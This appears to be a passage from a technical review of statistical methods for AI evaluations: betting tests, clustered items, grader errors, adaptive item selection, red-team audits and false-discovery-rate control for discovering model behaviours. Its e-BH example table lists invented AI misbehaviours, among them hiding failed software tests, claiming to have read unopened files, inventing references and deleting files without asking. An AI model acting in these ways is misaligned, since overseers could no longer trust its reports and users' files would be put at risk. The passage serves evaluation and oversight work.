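Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, treat the items as fixed and only their order as random, so they need no assumptions about the pool. In a pool of 500 items, ten versions of one question count as ten of the 500. The resulting intervals are barely narrower than those for ordinary sampling until the evaluators have drawn a sizeable share of the pool. For a single planned look at this pool, the simplest of their intervals is 2% narrower than the classical one after 22 items, 12% narrower after 120 and 28% narrower after 250.

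If the model's answers vary, the formula applies to the failures in one complete pass through the pool, and another pass might have a different number. If the evaluators drew the pool itself at random from a larger population, they can instead test a claim about that population, and the odds stay at 49 to 1.

### How near-copies multiply the evidence

Similar questions are a problem for claims about a population. Suppose a team writes question templates and makes five variants of each by changing names and numbers. The model fails either all five variants of a template or none, and it fails 2% of templates, so its failure rate is exactly at the limit.

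When the first variant fails, the wealth triples, as it should. The other four then fail too. As with reused items, the bettor still receives odds of 49 to 1 on failures that the record already predicts, so one piece of evidence multiplies the wealth by 3^5 = 243. The expected factor for a template is

0.02 × 243 + 0.98 × 0.812 ≈ 5.7

when it should be at most 1. A single failing template among the first twelve sets off the alarm. Within 120 items, the probability of a false alarm is about 23%, compared with 2.2% for independent items.

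Questions about the same passage of text form a similar cluster, and so do the steps of one agent episode (a single attempt at a task, made up of many actions). An agent that misreads its instructions at step 3 may act on the mistake for the next twenty steps.

Shuffling does not solve this problem. With a fixed stake, the final wealth is the same in any order, so the five variants still contribute a factor of 243.

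### Betting once per cluster

The repair is to treat each cluster as one observation. If Y is the share of a cluster's items that the model fails, the evaluators multiply the wealth by

1 + λ(Y − m)

A template that fails completely now triples the wealth once. The test is valid if the evaluators draw the clusters independently, no matter how the results within a cluster depend on each other. If clusters differ in size and the limit applies to the failure rate per item, the stake must be proportional to the cluster's size. Otherwise a few small clusters with many failures could outweigh large ones with none.

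The price is a smaller effective sample. The statistician Leslie Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language model evaluations, is

1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

where n̄ is the average cluster size and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size. The table applies this to 120 items in clusters of five. The last column estimates how many items the betting test needs to detect a failure rate of 6% when the limit is 2%. It assumes that all five results are identical in a share ρ of the clusters and independent in the rest.

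| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective size of 120 items | Items to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 120 | 117 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 86 | 136 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 40 | 260 |
| 1 | 5 | 24 | 560 |

If the items are independent, betting once per cluster only slightly delays an alarm, from 112 items to 117. But these figures use the best λ for each row, which falls from about 9.6 in the first row to 2.04 in the last. With λ at 9.6 and clusters of identical results, the wealth tends to shrink even at a failure rate of 6%. Evaluators who don't know the correlation can split their capital between several values of λ.

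*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (Wang, 2026) bets in this way to test whether models read stock price charts or just extrapolate the past trend. The model sees pairs of charts that differ in one signal. A pair scores 1 if the forecast moves in the direction that the signal implies, ½ if it stays the same and 0 if it moves the other way. Under the null hypothesis, the average score is ½. Pairs from the same asset and period are dependent, so the protocol groups them into an episode. It then either bets on each episode's average score or calculates one e-value per episode and multiplies the e-values. Wang notes that randomising the order of the pairs would not make a pair-by-pair test valid. The released code still reports the wealth pair by pair, but only as a descriptive statistic.

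Betting on whole episodes means waiting for them to finish. If many agent episodes run in parallel, the evaluators should enter the scores in the order the episodes started. Otherwise, if failed episodes tend to end quickly, the first scores will include too many failures.

### The earlier remedy for a fixed sample

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, for evaluations with one planned look. The usual standard error SE measures the uncertainty of an average score if the n questions are independent. The clustered version adds the products of deviations from the average s̄ for every pair of different questions in the same cluster:

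SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

If a model tends to get the questions in a cluster right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three evaluations. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains the same math problems in several languages. The last column shows the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

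| Evaluation | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error divided by usual error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

*evalci* (2026), a software library, estimates the error by resampling whole clusters instead of single questions. Such methods need many clusters. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests at a nominal 5% level have false positive rates of 8 to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that these intervals fail on small sets of clustered questions, but that intervals from a Bayesian model of the clusters do not.

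*Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (Lindon, 2026) extends clustered standard errors to repeated looks at the data. The evidence changes only when a cluster is complete, and the sample size is the number of clusters. The guarantee holds only in the limit of many clusters, so early alarms are less trustworthy. A test that bets on cluster averages between 0 and 1 has an exact guarantee from the first cluster.

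### Several answers to the same item

Evaluators often ask a model the same question several times. For a claim about a population of items, these answers form a cluster. If the first answer fails, the item is probably hard, so the conditional mean for the next answer is above the limit. The evaluators should therefore average the answers and bet once per item.

How much the extra answers help depends on how failures arise. Repeating the questions adds no information if a model always fails the same 2% of them, but if it fails every question 2% of the time, another answer is worth as much as another question. Miller works out a case in between, where failure probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. In that case, two answers per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

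When a claim is about a fixed benchmark, sampling new answers to the same questions provides new evidence, because the only randomness is in the model's sampling. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this with BB-EDGE, a method for deciding which models do better on a benchmark.

1. Before testing, the evaluators divide the benchmark into blocks, such as one block per dialogue. Results may depend on each other within a block but not between blocks.
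2. They run every model on the whole benchmark. Each complete run is called a replicate.
3. For each pair of models, they average the score differences within each block, rescaled so that 0.5 means a tie.
4. They multiply the wealth by one factor per block and look at it only after the replicate is complete.

For a block with average Y, the factor is

exp(λ_b(Y − μ₀) − ψ(λ_b)(Y − Ŷ)²), with ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ

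Here μ₀ is the boundary of the null hypothesis (0.5 if any advantage counts), and Ŷ is a prediction of Y from earlier replicates. The second term is a penalty that is small when the block's results are predictable.

The stake λ_b must be proportional to the number of items in the block. Suppose one model leads by 20 points on a block of algebra questions and trails by 20 on a geometry block of the same size. The models are tied overall, but a bettor who staked money only on algebra would grow rich. Gao and colleagues prove that proportional stakes are the only ones for which the linear part of the bet never favours the bettor when the benchmark average is within the null hypothesis.

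Simulations with ten models and 100 items compared BB-EDGE with an adaptation of SERPANT, which bets item by item and assumes a stream of independent items from one distribution. When that assumption held, SERPANT made at least one false claim in 0.6% of trials. This rose to 38.6% with dependent blocks of five items, 57.4% when different items favoured different models, and 89.6% with both. BB-EDGE made no false claims in 500 trials of each setting. SERPANT was not built for claims about a fixed benchmark, so the comparison shows how often an item-level test can err when it is used for the wrong claim.

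Larger blocks make the test slower. When items were independent, BB-EDGE identified the four best models after an average of 24 replicates with each item as its own block, and 75 with the whole benchmark as one block. With dependent blocks of five, it took 47.

The evaluators cannot tell from the scores whether the replicates are independent. Gao and colleagues warn that different random seeds do not ensure independence if runs share a cache, the state of a provider's system or a source of randomness in the grader. If a provider returns stored answers, the second replicate just repeats the first. Treating each run as a single block allows for any dependence within a run, but the runs must still be independent of each other.

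### Errors that many items share

An automated grader, often another language model, can invalidate the test even if the items are independent. Suppose it marks 1% of acceptable answers as failures and misses 10% of real failures. For a checkpoint exactly at the 2% limit, the measured failure rate is

0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 2.8%

The conditional mean is now above the limit, and the bound on the probability of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 24%. If the evaluators know the grader's error rates, they can test the measured rate against 2.8% instead. They can also have a person confirm every failure before it counts.

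Grading errors may also affect many items at once. For example, a grader may misread one style of answer, and a new checkpoint may use that style everywhere. Betting once per cluster cannot help, because all the items share the grader and so form one large cluster. If there is a 10% chance of a grading fault serious enough to set off the alarm, the probability of a false alarm is about 10%, however many items the evaluators use.

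Updating the grader during testing can shift the conditional mean in the same way, and the shift looks like a change in the model. Evaluators should keep the grader's version fixed. If they have to replace it, they can score stored answers from an earlier checkpoint with both versions to see how much the grading changed.

The test environment can change too. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for coding agents that had passed extensive checks before its release, and found defects in 28 tasks. In 43% of these, something outside the task, such as a software package or a website, had changed since the release. Repairing the benchmark raised some agents' accuracy by more than ten percentage points, although the two weakest of 19 agents scored lower. Longer time limits also eliminated a 20-point gap between two harnesses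 (the software that gives a model its tools) running GPT-5.4.

In a test for dangerous capabilities, a broken task understates what the model can do. The conditional mean is then too low, which causes no false alarms but can lead to a missed alarm or a false clearance. When someone repairs the task, the measured rate rises although the model has not changed. An alarm may then correctly indicate that the capability exceeds the limit, but developers would be wrong to attribute the rise to the latest stage of training.

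Running each task's known correct solution before an evaluation reveals changes that break that solution. Buchanan and colleagues relied on this check because cheaper AI auditors often disagreed about which tasks had this defect.

Adding or repairing items changes the benchmark average, so evidence about the old version does not carry over. BB-EDGE freezes the new version, restarts the wealth at 1, collects fresh replicates and gives each version its own share of α. In one simulation, the benchmark grew from 40 items to 70 and then 100, and each version received a third of the 5% α. The probability of any false claim stayed below 5%. BB-EDGE detected fewer real differences just after each restart, but it eventually detected more than a test that kept the original 40 items.

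## Can evaluators choose the next question from earlier results?

The tests described so far draw items evenly from a declared distribution, so most of the items are ones that nearly any checkpoint would pass. If the first few failures all involve attacks on web servers, the evaluators will want to try more of those attacks. They can do this validly by drawing items with known probabilities and correcting the results for those probabilities. A red team that chooses items by hunch has no known probabilities to correct for, so it has to test a different null hypothesis.

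### Weighting results by how likely their selection was

Suppose 90% of the items in the declared distribution are ordinary and 10% are hard. A checkpoint fails 1% of the ordinary items and 11% of the hard ones, so its overall failure rate is exactly at the 2% limit. After some early failures, the evaluators start drawing half of their items from the hard group. The checkpoint now fails the next item with probability 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 11% = 6%. The running example's bet is designed for this rate, so it would raise a false alarm after about 127 items on average.

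To correct this, the evaluators weight each result by its group's share of the distribution divided by the probability of drawing from that group.

| Group | Share of the distribution | Selection probability | Weight | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 1% |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 11% |

The expected weighted result is

0.5 × 0.01 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.11 × 0.2 = 0.02

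which is the checkpoint's true failure rate. The selection probabilities cancel out whatever their values, so the evaluators may change them after every result. If w is the weight, the factor for each item is 1 + λ(wx − m), and its expected value is at most 1 for any checkpoint within the limit. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

As in any betting test, the evaluators must fix the stake before they see the item, and here they must also fix the selection probabilities. Every item needs a nonzero chance of selection. If the evaluators always choose the item that looks most likely to fail, weighting cannot correct for the items they never draw.

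Choosing well can save a lot of testing. Suppose a checkpoint fails 1% of ordinary items and 51% of hard ones, or 6% overall. With even draws, an alarm takes about 112 items, but with half the draws from the hard group it takes about 27. If the checkpoint instead fails 6% of both groups, concentrating on hard items delays the alarm to about 170 items. (These estimates use the best stake in each case and ignore the overshoot.)

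### Small probabilities force small bets

A clearance test multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ(m − wx), so a failure with a large weight can greatly reduce the wealth. To keep the wealth from becoming negative, λ can be at most 1/(w − m), where w is the largest possible weight. With a limit of 2% and even draws, the largest allowed bet clears a checkpoint after 149 passes in a row. With the weights in the table, it takes 269. If the evaluators drew ordinary items only 1% of the time, each would have a weight of 90, and clearance would take about 13,500 passes. The bet must be small enough that a failure on an ordinary item would not make the wealth negative, even if no such failure ever occurs. This is also why SOLD avoids very small labelling probabilities.

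An alarm test has no such cap, because its bettor gains from failures. A confidence sequence does, because it must bet in both directions.

### Saving labels with predicted scores

*CELEUS* builds a confidence sequence for a model's average loss on a pool of N items, where a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0.

1. Before any grading, the evaluators run the model on the whole pool and predict its loss on each item. For multiple-choice questions, the prediction depends on how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers.
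2. A much smaller model answers the same items. The evaluators favour items where its answer conflicts with the prediction, for example because the tested model is confident but the small one disagrees.
3. They draw an item that they have not graded yet. They distribute 40% of the selection probability evenly over the remaining items and the rest according to these preferences.
4. They obtain the correct label, bet on the signal below, and stop when the interval is narrow enough.

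If q is the probability with which the evaluators drew the item, the signal is

(known losses + predicted losses of the other items) / N + (loss − prediction) / (N × q)

The first part uses predictions for the ungraded items, including the one just drawn, and the second part corrects those predictions. An item's prediction error enters with probability q and is divided by q, so on average the correction equals the total error of the remaining predictions divided by N. Bad predictions therefore make the signal noisier but don't bias it. The 40% reserve keeps the correction between −2.5 and 2.5, which prevents the stakes from becoming tiny.

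The guarantee requires bounded losses, predictions fixed beforehand, and selection probabilities that depend only on past results. The table gives the median number of labels needed for an interval five percentage points wide, across six pairs of models with 50 runs each.

| Benchmark | Items in the pool | Standard betting method, even draws | New signal, even draws, no predictions | Full method |
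|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (news topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method needed 54 to 62% fewer labels than the standard one. A version that drew items evenly and used no predictions already needed 37 to 46% fewer, so much of the saving does not come from choosing items. Predictions and selection together reduced the number of labels by a further 18 to 37% relative to that version.

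A safety evaluator may gain less. The method requires fewer labels but not fewer model runs, because it needs the model's output on every item in the pool. Fewer labels help if an expert has to grade each answer, but not if the main cost is running an agent for hours. An interval five percentage points wide is also too imprecise to show whether a model is within a 2% limit.

The pool must also be large if the claim is about a wider population. *CELEUS* widens the interval to allow for the difference between the pool and the population, which adds 6.6 percentage points on each side for a pool of 500 items. Reaching a total width of five points would take a pool of at least 3,500 items, even if the evaluators graded all of them.

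In a test closer to safety work, a classifier scored the toxicity of a model's continuations of 99,442 prompts. The full method needed a median of 529 scores over ten runs, 29% fewer than the standard method's 745.5. This comparison may overstate the saving, because the researchers chose how much of the probability to distribute evenly after trying five values on the same data.

Adaptive selection can easily produce unreliable intervals without such a signal. Cer-Eval, an earlier method, divides the pool into groups and keeps revising those groups using the same results that it uses to compute its intervals. In a simulation, its nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time when testing stopped, compared with 2.1% for the new method.

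### Saving model runs with earlier results

Hsu and Shekhar use a statistical model to predict, from earlier models' results, the probability that a new model will answer each question in a fixed set correctly. The statistical model updates these predictions after every result. Hsu and Shekhar build their confidence sequence on the predictions, so evaluators have to run the new model only on the questions they select.

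The method chooses the next question using the two ends of the current interval, which are the most important candidate values to reject. For any set of selection probabilities, it calculates how fast the logarithm of wealth should grow against each end. It then picks the probabilities that maximize the slower of the two growth rates.

Hsu and Shekhar compare two ways of updating wealth after each answer. The first bets on a signal much like the one above, and the second uses a likelihood ratio. For each candidate average, the second method finds the per-question success probabilities that have this average and are closest to the predictions. It then divides the predicted probability of the observed answer by the answer's probability under this closest set. If the predictions are exactly right, no other valid bet makes wealth grow faster on average for the same selection probabilities. Wrong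 predictions slow this growth directly, whereas in the first method they only add noise.

Both versions are valid even if the predictions are poor, provided that they use only past results and every question has a positive selection probability. The betting version is more sensitive to small probabilities. If h is the smallest one, the stake on the accuracy being higher than a candidate m can be at most

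1 / (m + 1/(Nh))

With 500 questions and m = 0.5, the maximum is 0.67 when every question is equally likely to be drawn. It falls to 0.05 if the rule spreads only 5% of the probability evenly across the questions and gives some question none of the other 95%.

The simulations, which used 500 questions each, don't support a general figure for the saving. Even when the method was given every question's true success probability, the betting version needed far more questions with the growth-seeking rule than with even draws. Using predicted probabilities instead, Hsu and Shekhar tried four selection rules on five kinds of new model, with 16 runs each. No rule was best in all five cases, and betting with even draws was competitive in each. They also warn that their simplified algorithm, which tests only a grid of candidate values, is not valid in general.

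Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) report larger savings in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*. They use the same kind of predictions and weighting, but evaluators choose the number of questions in advance and calculate one interval at the end. That interval was as narrow as the one from drawing up to five times as many questions with equal probability. Its coverage guarantee is approximate and holds only for large samples. Wu and colleagues calculate that a simple bound without this approximation would extend 1.57 on either side of the estimate after 1,200 questions, which is useless because accuracy lies between 0 and 1.

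Wu and colleagues recommend their method for monitoring checkpoints, among other uses. Earlier checkpoints' answers to the same questions can guide the selection of questions without invalidating the result, because the guarantee relies only on the random draws. As with any reused pool, the result applies only to the questions in that pool.

Adaptive selection also has practical drawbacks. *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a review of 119 papers by Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), notes that choosing items one after another takes longer than running them in parallel. Each model also answers different questions, which makes comparisons harder to reproduce. A developer comparing successive checkpoints may therefore prefer a common random sample, even if it needs more items.

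### What a red team's failures can show

A red team searches for inputs that make a model misbehave. The next prompt may come from someone's hunch or from a program that modifies the last successful attack, so the probability of choosing it is unknown. If 10 of 50 attempts succeed, the model may fail one ordinary request in ten or one in a million, and more attempts of the same kind do not give a better estimate of that rate.

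*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing claims about subgroups of inputs instead of the average over all inputs. A failure mode is a subgroup that makes up at least a share ε of all inputs and has an average score below a target q, where higher scores are better. The auditor repeatedly chooses a subgroup, draws an input from it at random and observes the score. The method uses two null hypotheses that represent opposing views of the audit.

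| | Null hypothesis | What its rejection supports |
|---|---|---|
| The model's null | Every subgroup with a share of at least ε scores at least q | Some sizeable subgroup scores below q |
| The auditor's null | From item m onwards, every subgroup the auditor chooses scores below q | At least one subgroup chosen since then scores q or higher |

The test of the model's null is an ordinary alarm test. Suppose the target is 85% correct answers and the auditor expects to find a subgroup where the model gets only 65% right. Each wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 0.35/0.15 ≈ 2.33, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.65/0.85 ≈ 0.76. Under the null, the model fails no more than 15% of the time on any sizeable subgroup, so the expected factor is at most 1 whichever subgroup the auditor picks. The test needs no weights because the null covers every possible choice. If the model's accuracy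 on the chosen subgroup is in fact 65%, the test raises an alarm after about 25 items.

An auditor may need time to find a weak subgroup, and early bets on good subgroups lose capital. Zhou and colleagues therefore also test versions that adjust the expected score as results arrive or divide the capital among possible starting points, as the mixture over change points does.

The test of the auditor's null starts at item m and bets on right answers. If the auditor has settled on weak subgroups by then, the wealth does not tend to grow. Zhou and colleagues prove that, before item m, any anytime-valid test has at most an α chance of correctly rejecting the auditor's null, because the auditor might still be about to find a failure mode.

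The two null hypotheses can never both be true, so each test can use the full 5%. They are both false if the model has a failure mode that the auditor does not find. Rejecting the auditor's null is then correct, and the model passes the audit despite its failure mode.

### When does passing mean that the model is safe?

Zhou and colleagues call an auditor "asymptotically consistent" if, whenever a failure mode exists, the auditor eventually settles on subgroups that score below the target. They prove that for such an auditor, as m grows without limit, the auditor's null is true exactly when the model's null is false. In that limit, passing the audit would mean that no sizeable subgroup scores below the target.

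The theorem does not guarantee this for any particular m. A search that always succeeds eventually may still need 10,000 items when m is 40, and the 5% error rate does not cover this risk. An auditor who keeps trying new subgroups may also choose good ones forever and never settle as the definition requires.

The definition of a subgroup is also broad, since any set of inputs with a large enough share counts. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same question and fails 1% of all questions. Those questions, together with another 4% that it answers correctly, form a subgroup with a 5% share and an accuracy of 80%. If the target is 85%, the model has a failure mode, although its overall accuracy is 99%. Few models could be free of failure modes in this sense, so a certificate that the model's null holds would rarely be true.

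For alarms, the most important condition is that prompts are drawn at random from the chosen subgroup. A red team that writes its own prompts usually violates this condition. A tester who chooses the subgroup "requests about network security" and then writes the most devious request they can has not drawn at random from it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that when prompts are generated, the conclusion applies to the generator's distribution. The failing subgroup may then be rarer in real use than the minimum share.

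A red team could meet the condition by naming a category and having a separate process draw items from it at random. The red team could choose each category on a hunch, and the 5% guarantee on an alarm would still hold. This would not help with a failure that only one exact phrase triggers, because such inputs are too rare to form a sizeable subgroup.

### How the audits performed

Zhou and colleagues tested their method with a program as the auditor, setting both the minimum share and the error level at 5%. After every result, the program retrained small neural networks to predict which inputs the model would get wrong.

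The main experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark and simulated whether the model answered them correctly. Each setting had 100 runs of up to 250 questions, with a target of 85% and m = 40. In settings where the model was worse at chemistry, the adaptive auditor detected the weakness much more often than auditors with fixed sampling plans. The version that both learned the failure rate and divided its capital among starting points did best. When given the location of the weakness in advance, an auditor needed only 15 to 25 questions.

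The auditors with fixed plans often passed models that had a failure mode. These verdicts were correct for the null hypothesis the auditors tested, but they show why a developer should not take a pass to mean that a model has no failure modes.

When the simulated model had no failure mode, no method reported one. This supports the guarantee less than it seems to, because the program usually took the single question with the lowest predicted accuracy, or 0.2% of the pool, instead of drawing at random from a subgroup of at least 5%. It then removed that question from the pool. The simulation could not reveal any harm from this shortcut, since every question had at least an 85% chance of a correct answer. With a real model, the program might learn to pick scattered hard questions and raise an alarm even though no subgroup it had named was below the target.

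The weaknesses were also large. In the most severe setting, the model answered only 25 to 40% of the 187 chemistry questions correctly. Its accuracy on the whole set was therefore at most 75%, so drawing enough questions evenly from that set would also have revealed a problem.

A second experiment used real results from a system that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The data covered 81 notes and 28 categories, for a total of 2,268 comparisons with human annotations. The system agreed with people 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The target was 83%, and the researchers ran 40 audits of up to 400 comparisons each. The auditor did not know the categories' accuracy but learned to concentrate on the weak ones, and the same version of the test again detected failures most often. Weak categories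 were much easier to find than a rare dangerous behaviour would be, because 11 of the 28 were below the target.

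## How are many evaluations and many observers combined?

A developer tests each checkpoint for many things, from hacking skill to flattery. Suppose there are 40 evaluations, each with its own betting test at the 5% level. Anytime validity limits each test's chance of a false alarm to 5% however often the developer checks the results, but it doesn't correct for running many tests. If the tests are independent and each has the full 5% chance of a false alarm, an acceptable model has an 87% chance of setting off at least one.

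### Which error rate suits which decision?

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm among all the evaluations. Statisticians call each rejection of a null hypothesis a discovery. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of discoveries that are false alarms, counting the share as zero if there are no discoveries.

An alarm that halts training should limit the family-wise error rate, because a single false alarm is enough to stop the run. A list of behaviours to investigate can include a few false entries, since investigators lose only some time on them. Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, recommend the false discovery rate (FDR) for this kind of filtering before more extensive follow-up. The two rates are equal if the model has no real problems, because every discovery is then false and the share of false entries is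 100% whenever there is a discovery.

To keep the family-wise error rate at 5%, the developer can divide the 5% equally among the 40 evaluations, so that each raises an alarm at a wealth of 800. In the running example, this increases the estimated number of items from 112 to 250. Ordinary tests with a fixed sample need a similar increase. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons multiplies the required sample by about 2.11. The developer can also divide the 5% unequally, giving more to the evaluations that matter most.

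### When may evaluators multiply e-values?

Evaluators may only want to know whether the model exceeds the limit on any evaluation. They can then combine the e-values into one. As with checkpoints that share items, averaging is valid under any dependence. For a product of two, the expectation is

E[E₁ × E₂] = E[E₁ × E[E₂ | E₁]]

This is at most 1 if the inner expectation is at most 1 for every possible value of E₁. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) gives this condition for multiplying e-values. The condition holds if the checkpoint is frozen and each evaluation draws its own new items. It can fail if two evaluations score the same transcripts, one for deception and one for sabotage, because a high e-value for deception may then make a high e-value for sabotage likely, even if the model is acceptable on both.

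Multiplying can be a poor choice even when it is valid. If one of the 40 evaluations has an e-value of 1,000 and the other 39 have 0.5 each, the average is about 25, enough for an alarm, but the product is about two billionths. If all 40 have an e-value of 2, the average is only 2 and the product is about a trillion. Averaging is better at finding one serious problem and multiplying is better at finding many slight ones, but neither shows which evaluation is over its limit.

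Evaluators can track the tests' average wealth over time and raise an alarm whenever it reaches 20, provided that all the tests are valid for the same record. They cannot instead average each test's highest wealth so far, because the error rate can then exceed α. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, construct two dependent tests for which it would be at least about 1.08 times α.

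### A shortlist from eight e-values

The e-BH procedure of Wang and Ramdas produces a list of rejected hypotheses with an FDR of at most α. It adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard method for p-values, to e-values. With K hypotheses, the evaluators sort the e-values from largest to smallest, find the last rank k at which the e-value is at least K/(kα), and reject every hypothesis down to that rank.

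The table applies this to eight invented behaviours with α at 5%, so the threshold is 160/k.

| Rank | Behaviour | E-value | Threshold | Meets it? | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agrees with users' false claims | 300 | 160 | yes | yes |
| 2 | Hides failed software tests | 70 | 80 | no | yes |
| 3 | Claims to have read unopened files | 60 | 53.3 | yes | yes |
| 4 | Invents references | 45 | 40 | yes | yes |
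| 5 | Ignores time limits | 15 | 32 | no | no |
| 6 | Deletes files without asking | 3 | 26.7 | no | no |
| 7 | Reveals private data | 0.8 | 22.9 | no | no |
| 8 | Insults users | 0.1 | 20 | no | no |

Rank 4 is the last to meet its threshold, so the list has four entries. It includes the behaviour at rank 2, even though that behaviour misses its own threshold. If the 5% had been divided equally, the list would have included only the behaviour at rank 1.

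The proof starts with a list of R entries, each of which has an e-value E of at least K/(αR). Each false entry makes up 1/R of the list, which is therefore at most αE/K. There are at most K false entries, and their e-values have expectations of at most 1, so the expected share of false entries is at most α. The proof does not require the e-values to be independent. The procedure for p-values needs an assumption about dependence, and without one its thresholds must be stricter by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is about 2.7 for eight tests.

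A later method, in *Bringing closure to FDR control* (2025), finds everything that e-BH finds and sometimes more. It accepts a list if, for every possible group of behaviours, the group's average e-value is at least the share of the list that belongs to the group, divided by α. One of these groups consists of exactly the behaviours that the model does not have. Its average e-value has an expectation of at most 1, so the expected share of false entries is again at most α. In the example, this method also puts "ignores time limits" on the list, with an e-value of only 15.

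These methods make more discoveries because strong evidence for some behaviours lowers the threshold for others. That makes them unsuitable for deciding whether to halt a training run. If the behaviour at rank 4 were a dangerous biological skill, an e-value of 45 would count as a discovery partly because of evidence that the model agrees with users' false claims.

Evaluators can recalculate the list after every item and stop at any time, but a behaviour on the list may later drop off. Suppose there are two behaviours and α is 5%, so a behaviour makes the list if its e-value reaches 40, or if both e-values reach 20. If the e-values are 30 and 10, neither behaviour makes the list. If they then change to 15 and 30, still neither does, but both would have if the evaluators had stopped collecting data on the first behaviour when its e-value was 30. Tavyrikov and colleagues show that e-values may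 come from different stopping times, provided that all the tests are valid for a common record. The evaluators can therefore stop testing a behaviour once its e-value is high, but they have to decide this at the time and not in hindsight.

### Tests that arrive over time

The e-BH procedure needs to know the number of hypotheses. A developer who keeps adding evaluations during training doesn't know it, and may have to act on each result before the next evaluation exists. Xu and Ramdas designed e-LOND for this situation. The evaluators fix a sequence of shares γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on that add up to at most 1. If there have been D discoveries before test t, that test gets the level

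α_t = α × γ_t × (D + 1)

and makes a discovery if its e-value reaches 1/α_t. With the shares 1/(t(t + 1)), the first test needs an e-value of 40. The tenth needs 2,200 if there have been no discoveries and 440 if there have been four. If the goal is to limit the family-wise error rate, the factor D + 1 has to go, and the tenth test needs 2,200 in either case.

The factor preserves FDR control because one false discovery is a smaller share of a longer list. Suppose test i makes a false discovery after D earlier discoveries. Its e-value E_i is then large enough that αγ_iE_i is at least 1/(D + 1). The list of discoveries now has at least D + 1 entries and never gets shorter, so this false discovery's share of it never exceeds αγ_iE_i. Adding up these bounds shows that the expected share of false discoveries is at most α, whatever the dependence between the tests.

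The e-LOND bound on the FDR covers all times at once, including times that depend on the results, such as the moment of the hundredth discovery. Developers may therefore also stop adding evaluations when they have enough discoveries. *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (2024) points out that a limit on the FDR at every fixed time does not in general cover such a stopping time.

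### Searching for behaviours with a limited false discovery rate

Language models can now propose and test hypotheses about other models. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how many of the resulting discoveries are real. A behaviour here means a pattern, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English for certain dishes, rather than a single striking example.

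The Google DeepMind researchers ran two text tasks and three image tasks. They tested several existing approaches, from asking the target model about itself to using an investigator agent that keeps a research log. To estimate the FDR, they tried to replicate each reported behaviour with 100 new queries. The estimated FDR was at least about 40% for every approach and above 90% for some.

They then spent half of each approach's query budget proposing behaviours and the other half testing them with new queries, and applied e-BH to the results. This lowered the FDR to around the 10% target, but also cut the number of true discoveries by 36% on average.

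Some of that loss comes from having to set a maximum number of hypotheses beforehand. If a search allows for 100 hypotheses and tests only 25, every threshold is four times as high as it needed to be. Using the actual number instead is risky because it can depend on the results. A search might stop adding hypotheses just when a false one has strong evidence by chance, and the smaller total would then lower the threshold that hypothesis has to meet.

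DISCO, a method by Madras and colleagues, limits this risk. The part of the system that chooses the next hypothesis receives only the broad range each earlier e-value falls in, never the model's answers. Testing of a hypothesis ends when its e-value reaches a preset maximum (50 in the main experiments) or after a fixed number of rounds (three). The final e-BH step can then use the actual number of hypotheses, with a correction for the information that still reaches the part choosing them. DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same 10% limit. The form of the guarantee used in these experiments has about a 3% chance of not applying to a given run.

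The guarantee covers a behaviour only for prompts generated the way the system generated them, and it doesn't hold if the search reuses data or revises a hypothesis after testing it. A low FDR also doesn't indicate what the search missed. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes another search with FDR control and warns that this search may miss rare or adversarial failures because it looks at typical responses. The computation it needs also makes it better suited to audits after the fact than to real-time monitoring.

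### When stopping depends on information outside the test

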